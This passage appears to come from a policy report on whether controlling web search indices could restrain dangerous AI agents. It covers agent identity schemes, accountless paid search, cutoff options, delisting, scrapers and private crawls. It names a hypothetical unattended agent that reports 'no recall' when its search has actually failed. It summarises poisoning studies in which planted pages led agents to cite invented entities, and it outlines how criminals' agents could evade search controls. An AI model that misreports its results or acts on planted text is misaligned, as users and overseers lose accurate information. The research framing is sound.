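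Several large companies now sign at least some requests. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does, and that Google signs a subset of its requests in an implementation it calls experimental. Amazon signs its agent service's browser traffic with one key for the whole service, and plans keys for individual customers. Meta began signing around October 12, but few of its requests were signed by the end of the month (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). Visa and Mastercard also use Web Bot Auth in their schemes for shopping agents (Lohe and Allen, *Securing agentic commerce*).

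Cloudflare's *The age of agents* says that an agent must follow the company's policy, as well as pass a signature check, to be listed as a "signed agent". One critic, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Attestation News*, called this "an allowlist for the open web". The critic has a point, because although an open standard lets anyone sign, Cloudflare decides which signers to list.

A search provider would learn little about a ChatGPT user from ChatGPT's signature. It could learn more from a delegated credential, which names both the person who gave permission and the agent acting for them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that such credentials work fairly well when one agent acts for one person. It found no production-ready standard for tracing permission back to a person when work passes from one agent to a second and then to a third.

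Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Agents are also easy to copy. If a criminal copied an agent and its credential, a search provider couldn't tell the copy from the original unless the credential was tied to a particular piece of hardware.

Technical proof that an agent has permission also doesn't show who is legally responsible for it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can't establish this, and propose a legal registry that ties each AI system to at least one identified person or organisation. A search provider could then refuse unregistered agents, but it would still have to trust the customer to say which registered agent was searching.

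An agent working in someone's own browser may look exactly like that person, so *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises services to limit risky actions, for example with a spending cap or a new request for confirmation, rather than rely on identification. This would help the bank that receives a payment request from the fraudster's victim, but it would help a search provider less because no single search in the fraud is obviously risky.

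### Searches for sale without an account

On November 12, 2026, Brave (2026) announced that agents could buy searches with USDC, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar, without an account or API key. Someone first transfers USDC to the agent's wallet, the software that holds its money. After that, a search works like this:

1. The agent sends its query to Brave without paying.
2. Brave's server replies with code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price and payment details.
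3. The agent signs a payment for that amount and sends the query again with the payment attached.
4. A facilitator, the service that verifies such payments and settles them on the blockchain, checks the payment. Brave runs its own.
5. Brave runs the search and returns the results with a receipt for the transaction, which is recorded on a public blockchain called Base.

Each search costs half a cent, the same as for customers with accounts. The takeover agent would make 30 payments, one for each search.

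Linkup (2026) described a similar service in March, before Brave introduced its own. Exa's *x402 guide*, You.com's *Machine Payments* and Tavily's documentation describe others. Tavily advertises its version as having "no human in the loop".

These purchases are only partly anonymous, because Brave still receives the query, the network address it came from and the wallet that paid for it. Brave could group queries by wallet to look for suspicious patterns, much as it could with an account, and refuse payments from a particular wallet. However, the agent's owner can create a new wallet for free in seconds and hide the network address by using a rented machine.

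The money may be easier to trace than the agent. Anyone can look up a wallet's payments on the blockchain and see where its USDC came from. Many people buy digital currency from exchanges that must verify their customers' identities, so police could follow the payments back to an exchange and ask it for the buyer's name. A careful criminal could make this harder by buying USDC from another person or passing it through several wallets.

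Circle, which issues USDC, could also freeze the money in a wallet, as it did in 2022 to wallets that the US Treasury had sanctioned. This would stop the wallet from paying any of the five search providers, but it is a drastic response to a few suspicious searches.

Customers without accounts may leave more complete search records than verified ones. You.com doesn't offer zero data retention for searches without an API key, so it might keep queries paid for from an anonymous wallet while deleting those of a large company whose identity it knows. After a crime, investigators could have the anonymous customer's queries without knowing who sent them, but have no record of what the company searched for.

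The providers can still set conditions. Tavily says that using its accountless service means agreeing to its terms. But a contract is of little use against someone the company can't identify, except as a reason to block their wallet.

Google's Web Search Service API reportedly requires every request to include a client ID tied to a partner agreement, so Google could cut off a partner without worrying that it would return under another name. But someone building an agent at home can't use the service, whereas anyone with a few cents of USDC can use Brave's new option.

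### Cutting off a key, a customer, an agent or a model

A search provider that finds a dangerous agent has to decide how much access to cut off. The table shows four options. The speeds are estimates of how long each would take once someone had made the decision.

| Target | Who could order it | Speed | What stops | Who suffers from a mistake | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | The customer or the search provider | Minutes | Every program that uses the key | One project, or several that share the key | The provider's support staff |
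| One customer | The search provider, a court, or a government through sanctions | Minutes | All the customer's agents | The customer and everyone it serves | The provider, then a court |
| One agent | Its deployer, or a search provider that can identify it | Minutes to a day | That agent, until someone restarts it under a new identity | Usually one user or team | The deployer |
| Every deployment of a model | The model provider if it hosts the model, otherwise probably a government | Minutes if hosted, perhaps weeks if open-weight | Deployments whose operators admit to using the model | Everyone who relies on the model | A court |

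Withdrawing a key is the least disruptive option, but only if the customer uses separate keys for separate agents. If a company runs ten agents on one key, withdrawing it to stop a dangerous agent also stops the other nine. Otsuka and colleagues describe a safer arrangement in which a vault holds the real key and gives each agent a reference to it. The company can then cancel one agent's reference without affecting the others.

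Cutting off a customer stops all its agents, but it also harms more people if the provider is wrong. If the fraudster bought searches from a reseller, closing the reseller's account would also cut off the reseller's other customers. The index owner would do better to give the reseller an hour or two to find and block the fraudster, and to suspend the whole account only if the reseller did nothing.

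Verifying a customer's identity matters most after the provider has closed the account. Without verification, the fraudster could return with a new email address and payment card. A provider that had checked the fraudster's identity could recognise the name, but other providers would not know about the ban unless the companies shared a list. A shared list would work better, but anyone listed by mistake could lose access to every provider at once, so it would need a fast way to correct errors.

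A provider can target a single agent only if it can tell that agent's requests apart from others. Amazon's single signing key doesn't allow this, since a website that blocked the key would block every customer of the service. Keys for individual customers would be an improvement, but one customer might still run hundreds of agents.

Websites can also be slow to stop accepting a revoked key. Web Bot Auth has no way to notify them that a key should no longer be trusted. An operator whose key has been stolen can only remove the key from its published list, and each website keeps accepting it until the website refreshes its copy. In Meunier and Major's example, websites may keep that copy for 24 hours. An agent making one search every ten seconds could make 8,640 more in that time. A website that knows about the theft can block the operator's address immediately, but this would also block the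 operator's other agents.

Search providers might want to cut off every deployment of a popular model if researchers discovered that it helped people make weapons. If the model were hosted, the company running it could switch it off, so search providers wouldn't need to act. If it were an open-weight model, search providers couldn't tell from a query which model wrote it. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to include a digital fingerprint of the model in its identity document, so that changing the model would invalidate the document. However, someone running a model privately could still present another model's fingerprint, unless special hardware confirmed which model was running.

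Microsoft gave customers three months' notice when it closed the Bing Search APIs for business reasons. A government that ordered search providers to cut off a model's access within hours would need a law specifying who decides, on what evidence, and how the model's developer could challenge the decision.

Any of these measures could start as a short suspension. A person would then have three days to review the evidence and either restore access or give the customer written reasons for not doing so.

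### Removing pages from search results

An index owner could delist dangerous pages, removing them from everyone's results, instead of deciding which customers are dangerous. This would also work for customers without accounts, and nobody would have to monitor queries. Courts and regulators already make search engines delist pages for other reasons.

In 2014, the EU's highest court ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove outdated or irrelevant links from the results for their name, even if the page is lawful and stays online. Mario Costeja González had complained that searches for his name returned old newspaper notices about the sale of property to pay a debt. People have since asked Google to delist millions of pages, and it has delisted roughly half of those it has reviewed.

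These removals are deliberately narrow. The page stays in the index, and people can still find it by searching for other words on it. Such a removal protects a private person from casual curiosity, but it would hardly slow an agent that tries 20 different queries. To keep a weapon recipe from agents, an index owner would have to remove the page from all results, including those it sells through its API.

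A Canadian case shows how easily a publisher can get around the removal of individual pages. Equustek, a technology company, was trying to stop a former distributor from selling copies of its product. Google removed 345 of the distributor's pages from its Canadian results, but the distributor moved the material to new pages. A court then ordered Google to delist the distributor's websites worldwide, and Canada's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017. Later that year, a US judge ruled that Equustek could not enforce the order in the United States.

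Removing whole websites is harder to evade but would hide many harmless pages. That might be acceptable for a site devoted to selling stolen designs, but not for a scientific journal with one dangerous paper. The journal could appeal through a process like the one Google must offer publishers in the UK. But during the appeal, scientists who needed the paper would not find it in their search results either.

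Removal orders also have limited geographic reach. The EU's highest court decided in 2019 that European privacy law doesn't require Google to delist pages worldwide. In the United States, courts have treated search results as speech, so a government order to remove a lawful scientific page would probably face a constitutional challenge. Each order also covers only the companies it names, so an order against Google would leave the page in Brave's index.

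Publishing a list of removed pages would itself be dangerous. Google sends copies of many legal removal requests to Lumen, a public archive that researchers use to study censorship. If it did the same with dangerous pages, an agent could use the archive to find them. Keeping the list secret would prevent this, but then outsiders could not check whether the index owner was also hiding pages for political or commercial reasons. Giving an independent body access to the full list might be a reasonable compromise.

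Delisting seems most useful for the few pages that contain rare and very dangerous details. It would not stop the fraudster, whose agent looks for ordinary staff pages and conference programmes that companies want people to find.

### Checks that rise with volume and sensitivity

A search provider could vary its checks by customer, asking for more information from those who search more or want more sensitive material. No provider is known to use the scheme below, and its numbers are illustrative.

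| Level | Searches per day | What the customer provides | What the search provider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Up to 1,000 | A payment card or wallet | Leaves out a short list of highly dangerous pages |
| Registered | 1,001 to 100,000 | Verified identity and an emergency contact | Issues separate keys for separate agents |
| Audited | More than 100,000 | The same, plus a yearly audit | Requires a user number on every query, so that it can block one user |

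Customers at every volume level would have to verify their identity and show a professional need, as a vaccine laboratory could, before getting the dangerous pages. This would do less harm than removing the pages for everyone. The yearly audit resembles the checks on companies that receive Google's search data, but it would cover how the customer handles dangerous users.

A hobbyist might run an open-weight model at home and give it ten research tasks a day. At 30 searches per task, the agent would make 300 searches a day, which would cost $1.50 at Brave's price. The hobbyist would stay at the open level, give no name, and probably never notice the missing pages.

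The daily limit would hardly hinder the fraudster either. Four searches on each of 300 manufacturers makes 1,200 searches, which costs $6. That exceeds the limit, but the fraudster could split the work over two days or two wallets. A daily limit of 100 searches would be harder to evade, but it would stop the hobbyist after three tasks.

One solution would be to give each person a single allowance without asking for a name. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues notes that a credential can show that a real person is responsible for an agent without revealing who that person is. Each wallet could carry such a credential, so that someone who opened ten wallets would still get only one allowance. Criminals could still pay other people for their credentials, but this would cost more than creating new wallets does now.

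A start-up whose 2,000 users each ran one task a day would make 60,000 searches, costing $300. It would have to verify its identity once and name an emergency contact, which seems a small burden for a business of that size. If a user turned out to be a fraudster, the search provider could withdraw the affected agent's key and ask the start-up to find the user.

Growth would be a bigger problem for the start-up, which would need an audit once it had more than about 3,300 daily tasks. Its yearly search bill would then be around $180,000, and a $50,000 audit would add more than a quarter to that. Requiring audits only above a million searches a day would be more reasonable, since the yearly bill at that level would be about $1.8 million. Companies below that threshold could still put user numbers on their queries without an audit.

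A large AI laboratory that makes 50 million searches a day would pass any identity check, even though its own agents might be dangerous. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested very capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The court has not yet decided whether this is true. Knowing that the customer was OpenAI would not have helped a search provider prevent such an attack.

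The search provider would also be very reluctant to cut off a laboratory with millions of users. It could instead require the laboratory to use separate keys for its public assistant and the agents it was still testing. If a test agent began researching a real company's computer systems, the provider could suspend the test keys within minutes without interrupting the public assistant.

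## Could an agent manage without the controlled indices?

If Google, Microsoft and Brave all refused to serve an agent, it could still search the web, usually very cheaply. It could get Google's results through a scraper, open websites directly, search a downloaded copy of part of the web, or use an index in another country. Most of these substitutes are less reliable than licensed search, and some are much less complete. Google and Brave both made scraping harder in 2026. A large scraping company said in September that it had fixed the problem, but a small cooperative's search tool nearly stopped working in November.

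The loss would matter only for tasks that need search, such as the fraudster's research into finance staff, suppliers and conference dates.

### Buying Google's results from a scraper

A scraper is the closest substitute for a licence because it sells the search engine's own results, with the same coverage and freshness. SerpApi, an Austin, Texas company with about 42 staff, sells Google's results to customers that include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and Perplexity, according to The Next Web's *Google scraped the web to build itself*. PPC Land's *Google sues SerpApi over search scraping in copyright lawsuit* (2025) reports Google's estimate that SerpApi sends it hundreds of millions of automated searches a day. SerpApi offers 250 free searches a month, enough for eight tasks like the takeover assessment.

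Search engines can interrupt scrapers at any time, which is the scrapers' main weakness. Brave calls scrapers "inherently unstable and legally uncertain". Brave has an interest in saying this because it sells an alternative, but Google has taken scrapers to court and changed its results pages to obstruct them.

### Google's lawsuit against SerpApi

In January 2025, Google introduced SearchGuard, a system that sends a small test program to visitors it doesn't recognise. An ordinary browser runs the program and returns the result without the person noticing. Most automated systems can't do this, so SearchGuard blocks them. Google says that SearchGuard stopped SerpApi at first, but that SerpApi soon found ways to pass its searches off as human.

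Google sued SerpApi on December 19, 2025, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This US law forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, or supplying tools for doing so. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accused SerpApi of reselling content that Google licenses from others, such as the images in Knowledge Panels, the boxes of facts that appear with some search results.

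Google asked for $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If SerpApi made 200 million searches a day, even the minimum would come to $40 billion a day. SerpApi's chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, pointed out that Google's figures, taken literally, would exceed the US economy.

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case on July 20, 2026. PPC Land explains that the judge treated two kinds of results page differently:

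- Some pages contain no copyrighted content. Google had itself described its results as compilations of public information that "may" come with copyrighted material. The DMCA doesn't protect access to uncopyrighted material, so Gonzalez Rogers dismissed these claims permanently.
- Other pages include a licensed image or similar item in a Knowledge Panel. Here the law requires the barrier to operate with the copyright owner's authority. Google argued that its licences implied this but gave no details of their terms. Gonzalez Rogers gave it 21 days to try again.

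Google lost because of what SearchGuard protects. The judge sided with Google on several other points, including that it could sue without owning the copyrights and that it had adequately alleged that SerpApi got around SearchGuard.

Google filed a narrower complaint against SerpApi on August 10. According to Search Engine Journal, the complaint described one licence that requires Google to make commercially reasonable efforts to protect a partner's content from outside access, and another that requires Google to ensure third parties cannot download the licensed material. SerpApi's *Google tried again. We're moving to dismiss their claims a second time* says Google dropped its arguments about Shopping and Maps.

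Gonzalez Rogers dismissed this version too, on November 9, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Google had until November 30 to add the missing details about its licences, the copyright owners, and the content SerpApi took, or the dismissal would become permanent. It is unclear whether Google met the deadline.

Google may have had a reason not to try again. Meredith Rose, a DMCA specialist at the non-profit Public Knowledge, argued after the first ruling that Google had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner". Google doesn't license everything in its Knowledge Panels. If it argued that the panels were full of copyrighted material, the owners of the unlicensed parts could sue it.

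Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not rule in July that scraping is lawful, though SerpApi (2026) called the ruling a win for "all who depend on an open internet". Google brought only DMCA claims, so the rulings don't settle whether it could win on other grounds, such as breach of its terms of service.

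A safety law wouldn't need to rely on copyright. Legislators could require everyone who sells search results, including scrapers, to verify their customers. SerpApi has an office and a named chief executive, so an American regulator could enforce such a rule against it about as easily as against Brave. Enforcing it against scrapers based abroad would be harder.

### Reddit's lawsuit against SerpApi and Perplexity

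Reddit got further with a similar argument in New York. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in October, accuses SerpApi, the Lithuanian scraper Oxylabs, AWMProxy, and Perplexity of taking Reddit posts from Google's results. It compares them to bank robbers who can't get into the vault, so they attack the armoured truck carrying the cash.

The court let most of the DMCA claims against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The court held that SearchGuard could count as an access control even though people can read the same pages freely, and compared it to a door that uses facial recognition to admit residents but not other visitors. It distinguished the California case because Reddit had described specific terms in its agreement with Google, and Google had not done so in its first complaint.

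The court also found that Perplexity might have broken the law, because Reddit plausibly alleged that Perplexity ran the searches and set their parameters. If Reddit proves this at trial, an AI company that uses a scraper could be liable along with the scraper. That risk would worry a start-up's investors, and it may worry OpenAI, since Oxylabs appears to be one source of ChatGPT's results. It would probably not deter a fraudster, who would already be breaking more serious laws.

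### How Google and Brave made scraping harder

Google had been making its results more expensive to collect since September 2025, when it removed an option to show 100 results on one page. Companies that track where websites rank on Google then had to make ten requests instead of one. DataForSEO, a data company, found a way to cut the extra cost by 80%, but Google blocked the method within five days. The change had little effect on agents, because they rarely need more than the first page of results.

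Google's next change affected agents more directly. Until the summer of 2026, each search result contained the address of the page it led to. Google then began replacing these addresses with links to its own site, which forward visitors to the page. An outside observer first reported the new links on June 23, and Google confirmed on August 26 that it was introducing them. *Google forces rank trackers into 500 to 1,000 requests per query* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Google as saying that it regularly acts against "evolving forms of abuse". Google didn't say whether it meant AI companies, rank trackers or both.

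The title of Rijo's article suggests that a ranking tracker might need 500 to 1,000 requests to find every address in five pages of results. An agent needs only the addresses it will open or cite, perhaps three or four per search, so the new links add far fewer requests to its work. Titles, snippets and rankings stayed readable, so the fraudster's agent could still get a finance director's name from a snippet. The takeover agent would find it harder to open the target's accounts.

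On September 5, SerpApi said it was again supplying direct addresses. Rijo (2026), in *SerpApi restores direct URLs after Google goto redirect rollout*, notes that the company didn't say when the problem had begun or what share of results it had affected. Practical Ecommerce observed that, for a time, AI platforms kept searching Google but cited Google's forwarding links instead of the original pages.

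Google then seems to have made scraping harder. *Google More Successful In Blocking Scrapers & Tracking Tools* (Schwartz, 2026) reported signs that Google had been stopping more scrapers since about September 13. *SERP Data Providers Say Google Is Throttling Goto Result Links* (Southern, 2026) reported that data companies said in November that Google was limiting how many of the new links they could use from each results page. None of these reports measures how many scraped searches still succeed, so we can't tell how much of the market Google has closed.

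Brave said in November that Google had pushed scrapers toward Brave's search engine by hiding the addresses in its results, and announced that it would hide the addresses in its own results too. *Brave Search to encrypt result links after Google's scraping crackdown* (Lekander, 2026) describes the purpose as curbing bulk scraping.

One day after publishing that explanation, Brave started letting agents buy searches without an account. The timing suggests that it wanted scrapers to become paying customers, though Brave didn't say so. Brave's measures against scraping protect its income but don't identify who is searching. A scraper that switched to the paid service could pay half a cent per search and remain anonymous.

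### A cooperative that lost its free search

Free software offers another way to search without a licence. SearXNG, for example, sends a query to several search engines and combines the results. Anyone can run it on their own server, but it has no index and works only while those engines respond to its queries.

A cooperative called Inference used SearXNG to provide web search in its members' AI chat service. On November 24, the Inference cooperative's support log reported that the links in many answers no longer worked and that the text behind them was often thin or missing. A test of each search engine from the cooperative's server found that most had become unusable:

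| Search engine | What happened |
|---|---|
| Brave | Returned hidden addresses, so every link was dead |
| DuckDuckGo | Demanded proof of a human visitor, and answered only about one query in five through another tool |
| Google and Mojeek | Refused the requests |
| Startpage | Demanded proof of a human visitor |
| Bing | Answered, but with irrelevant local results |
| Yahoo | Worked |

The cooperative switched to Yahoo that day, and the links worked again. But Yahoo takes its results from Bing, so the cooperative now depended on Microsoft's index through a service that could block it at any time.

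Its 53 members had made only 4,449 searches in 30 days, about 148 a day. The hobbyist in the previous section's example, whose agent does ten research tasks a day, would make twice as many alone. But the engines may have objected to the kind of server rather than the number of searches, so a hobbyist's experience could differ.

The cooperative could replace its free search cheaply. It recommended Brave's licensed service, which it calculated would cost about $17 a month after the free credit, or roughly 33 cents per member. Tavily would cost about $27, and You.com's free credits would last about four and a half months. So the blocking gave the cooperative a good reason to buy a licence but didn't stop its members from searching.

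The cooperative would have been in a much worse position if a government had also required sellers to refuse it. It had listed alternatives including Marginalia, a free non-commercial index with small coverage, and specialised services such as Wikipedia and catalogues of research papers, but it considered these useful only as supplements.

### Opening websites directly

An agent with a browser can go straight to a site it knows without using a search engine. The only expense is the agent's own processing, and the pages are up to date. The takeover agent could open the target's website, find the investor section, and follow a link to the latest accounts. The fraudster's agent could find a manufacturer's staff page the same way.

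This works well when the agent knows where to look, but badly when the hard part is finding the page that has the answer, as with the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Online encyclopedias, directories and sites' own search boxes help, but each covers only part of the web.

Websites can also block the agent. Cloudflare, for instance, now blocks agents by default from pages with advertisements on new customers' sites. A company's staff page usually has no advertisements, so this default wouldn't protect the manufacturer.

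### Downloaded copies of the web

Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has published free copies of web pages since 2008. Each recent release contains more than 2 billion pages. Anyone can look up an address in the collection, but to search the text they have to build their own index. A skilled hobbyist could index a selected part of the collection, but indexing all of it would take many terabytes of storage and a lot of time.

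Common Crawl copies only some of each site's pages and leaves out sites that refuse its crawler, including many newspapers. Its copies are usually weeks or months old. The takeover agent might therefore miss the target's latest accounts, and the fraudster's agent might miss a newly announced conference. The names of a company's finance staff change less often, so an old copy might be good enough.

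Old copies are most useful for technical knowledge, because scientific methods go out of date slowly. This weakens the argument for controlling search even where it is strongest, which is for an open-weight model whose training left out dangerous biology. If the missing details are in an open scientific paper, someone could download a large collection of papers before any restriction began and let the model search it locally. Chen and colleagues' experiment with about 100,000 stored documents suggests that capable agents search such collections well when they contain the right document.

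No provider can later withdraw a downloaded collection, and outsiders can't see the queries run on it. If restrictions on licensed search led technically skilled people to build private indices, investigators would lose logs that might have helped them solve a crime.

The Open Web Index, from an EU-funded group of research institutes and computing centres, publishes files that are already prepared for searching, so building a search engine from them takes less work than using Common Crawl's files. The group opened a pilot version in 2025. The index is much smaller than Google's, but users can download parts of it and run their own search engines.

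### Indices in other countries

Ecosia, a German search company, and Qwant, a French one, set up European Search Perspective in 2024 to build an index they could use themselves and license to others. It began supplying some French results in 2025 and aimed to answer about half of Qwant's and Ecosia's French queries, and a third of their German ones, by the end of that year. The index might be adequate for an agent researching a French manufacturer, but probably not for one looking for an obscure English document.

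An agent that used European Search Perspective's index would not depend on American companies, but its access could still be controlled. The company chooses its customers, as Microsoft does, and a European law could require it to verify them. If the United States and the EU adopted similar rules, the European index would hardly be a substitute.

Yandex and Baidu are larger and harder for the United States to regulate. Both sell search through cloud services, and neither the Russian nor the Chinese government is likely to enforce an American rule about dangerous agents. Each is strongest in its own country's language, but Kagi already licenses Yandex's results, which suggests that they are also useful to people who search in English.

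Foreign indices still set their own terms of use. Chinese law generally requires online services to check their customers' real names, so an American fraudster might face a stricter identity check at Baidu than at Brave. Baidu would also see the fraudster's queries, and the Chinese government might too. A criminal might accept that, but a Western bank or drug company would be very reluctant to.

### A private crawl

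Copying web pages is cheap. In 2025 the programmer Andrew Chan fetched just over a billion pages in about 25 hours, on computers he rented for $462. At that rate, fetching 40 billion pages once, as many as Brave claims to have in its index, would cost less than $20,000.

This comparison leaves out most of what makes an index expensive. Chan's crawler didn't run JavaScript, so it would have missed the text on many modern sites. The harder work of removing spam, ranking pages and gaining access to sites that block new crawlers would remain.

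But a fraudster doesn't need a general index. Suppose the agent has a list of 300 manufacturers from a trade directory and copies 50 pages from each one's website. At Chan's rate, those 15,000 pages would cost less than a cent. They would contain most of what the agent wants, apart from the conference dates, and no search provider would see any queries.

Private crawling is therefore a good substitute only when the agent has already chosen its targets. A criminal searching the whole web for companies with a particular weakness would need someone else's index.

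### The substitutes compared

The ratings below combine the evidence above with general reasoning, since no published study compares these options for agents.

| Substitute | Cost | Coverage | Freshness | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraper | Free for a few tasks, then a fee | That of the search engine it copies | Same as the engine's | The search engine, courts or a regulator |
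| Free tool that combines engines | A small server | Whichever engines still answer | Same as the engines' | Each search engine |
| Direct browsing | The model's processing | Sites the agent knows or can reach by links | Current | Each website |
| Common Crawl | Storage and engineering | Billions of pages, with many gaps | Weeks or months old | Nobody, after the download |
| Open Web Index | Storage and some engineering | Smaller than the commercial indices | Depends on the last download | Nobody, after the download |
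| European Search Perspective | A licence | Best in French and German | Regularly updated | Its owners or European regulators |
| Yandex or Baidu | A fee | Best in Russian or Chinese | Regularly updated | Their owners or governments |
| Private crawl | Low for chosen sites, high for the whole web | Sites that admit the crawler | As recent as the last visit | Each website |

An agent could combine several of these methods. It might search a downloaded collection for background, visit a company's website for current details, and use a scraper's free searches only for the rest. This would be slower than using Brave, and someone would have to set it up, although a good coding agent could now do much of the setup.

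### Who would be hindered most

The next table estimates what would happen to five kinds of user if every licensed search provider in the United States and Europe refused to serve them.

| Actor | Likely substitutes | How much the loss would hinder it | What else restrains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI laboratory | Its own index, scrapers and private crawls | Severely at first if it relied on one supplier, much less if it had an index | Regulators, courts, business customers and its reputation |
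| Start-up | Scrapers and foreign indices | Severely, because customers expect a reliable and lawful product | Its model provider, cloud provider, investors and courts |
| Hobbyist with an open-weight model | Free tools, direct browsing and downloaded collections | Moderately, and less for someone with technical skill | Little beyond ordinary law |
| Criminal group | Scrapers, other people's accounts and crawls of chosen targets | Slightly for planned attacks on known targets, moderately for wide searches | The police, if they can identify it |
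| State | A domestic search engine and its own crawls | Hardly at all | Other states |

Large laboratories differ in how much they depend on one search provider. If Brave refused to supply Anthropic, Claude's web search could become much worse until Anthropic found another supplier, whereas ChatGPT has several sources to fall back on. But a government worried about either company's agents could give orders to the company directly, without going through its search provider.

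The start-up would suffer most. It can't promise its customers a service that might fail whenever Google changes its links, and the Reddit case could expose it to a lawsuit if it used a scraper. It also has the most to lose from disobeying the rules. Its model provider can already read its agents' conversations and close its account, so control of search would add relatively little to the existing control over it.

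A restriction on licensed search would therefore mainly constrain companies that governments can already influence by other means. The states and well-organised criminals that cause the most concern could work around it.

The main exception is a person with limited skills who runs an open-weight model privately. No model provider watches that person, and the cooperative's experience shows that free search can fail even for people who know how to run a server. A would-be fraudster like this might give up or turn to a hosted assistant, which could detect the fraud. We don't know how many dangerous users fit this description.

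Timing could also matter. If a government announced that unverified customers would lose search in six months, a criminal group would have time to download a collection or open an account abroad. If a provider cut off one suspected fraudster without warning, the agent might stop halfway through its research, before it had learned who paid the manufacturer's invoices. The fraudster could find another supplier, perhaps within an hour, but would have to be there and know that search was the problem.

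## What harm could come from concentrated control?

When many assistants depend on one index, a technical fault on the owner's side can stop them all, and one false page near the top of the results can mislead them all. The owner can also favour its own assistant over rivals, or hide pages that a government dislikes. A scheme for cutting off dangerous agents would make both abuses easier, because it would give index owners an official reason to refuse customers and remove pages. More index suppliers would reduce all these dangers but also give a dangerous agent more places to search.

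### When one supplier fails

Early on May 23, 2024, Bing stopped working for much of the world. Copilot, DuckDuckGo and ChatGPT's web search failed with it (SiliconANGLE, *Global outages hit Microsoft Bing, DuckDuckGo, ChatGPT Search and Copilot*, 2024), as did the search engine Ecosia (Search Engine Land, *Bing Search back online after 5-hour outage*). OpenAI said Bing's failure had partly disabled ChatGPT's browsing from 10:10 p.m. to 6:50 a.m. Pacific time (Weatherbed, *Microsoft outage took down Copilot, DuckDuckGo, and ChatGPT search features*). Anyone who switched from ChatGPT to DuckDuckGo that morning would have run into the same outage.

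People could still use Google, so most were only inconvenienced. A failed search might cause more harm when an agent is working unattended. If the agent checks every night whether a manufacturer has recalled a medicine, and its search returns an error, it might report that it found no recall.

ChatGPT now has several sources of results, so a Bing outage would probably disrupt it less than before. Assistants that rely on one outside index are still exposed to outages, and a second supplier helps only if it uses a different index.

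The cause of Cloudflare's outage on November 18, 2025 matters more for safety schemes. A change to a database's permissions put duplicate entries in a file that Cloudflare's software uses to tell bots from people. The file doubled in size and exceeded a built-in limit, which crashed the software. Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes, so the fault spread quickly. Most traffic failed for about three hours, in what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019. ChatGPT, Claude and X were among the services affected, according to Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025). On an older part of the network, websites stayed up, but every visitor got a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also blocked many people.

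A shared list of banned search customers could fail in the same way. It would have to reach every provider within minutes to stop a fraudster's agent, so a faulty list could lock out thousands of innocent businesses just as fast. Providers could try each new list on a small part of their traffic first and keep the old one if the new one was twice as long, though this would give the fraudster a few more minutes.

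### When many agents read the same false page

An index owner decides which page an agent sees first, and agents seem to trust that page too much. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested models on a collection of 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, so that they couldn't answer from memory. Agents could search and read as much as they liked. When one false article appeared at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. It barely searched more, making 6.6 tool calls per question instead of 6.5, and the models stayed confident in their wrong answers. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

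Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, put their unreliable page last instead of first, after five real Google results. They tested 17 models on 300 questions. GPT-4.1-mini gave an unsafe answer 90.5% of the time when it was handed the results, and 57.4% of the time when it could plan its own research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one 4.6% of the time when it could choose its own searches. These rates overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers kept only questions on which the page had already misled a small model. Having another model filter the results first cut unsafe answers by roughly half.

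Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The gap between 4.6% and 90.5% suggests that a better model can resist much of this, but many people will keep running small, cheap models.

An outsider can plant false text without controlling the ranking. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that research agents keep returning to the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group of product comparisons. The researchers then simulated changes to such pages. Adding 12 words to a Reddit result led one agent to recommend Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant near Austin that doesn't exist. Across several topics, adding as few as 13 words to one result got an invented name into 38% to 51% of the reports whose agents had received the altered text.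 Excluding all user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

Liu, Hong and colleagues tested this on real services in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). They made up a concept and posted about it on public websites, and 8 of 10 AI search services cited the posts within a week. They also paid a marketing firm $14 to publicise a made-up research topic. The firm published 13 posts, and one service cited one of them within an hour. An invented concept is the easiest case because no accurate page competes with the false ones.

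### How often propaganda gets through

The best-known real case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). Three groups tested chatbots for Russian propaganda in 2025 and got very different results. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, asked four chatbots over 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages (Desmarais, *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds*, 2025).

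| Study | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Repeated a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
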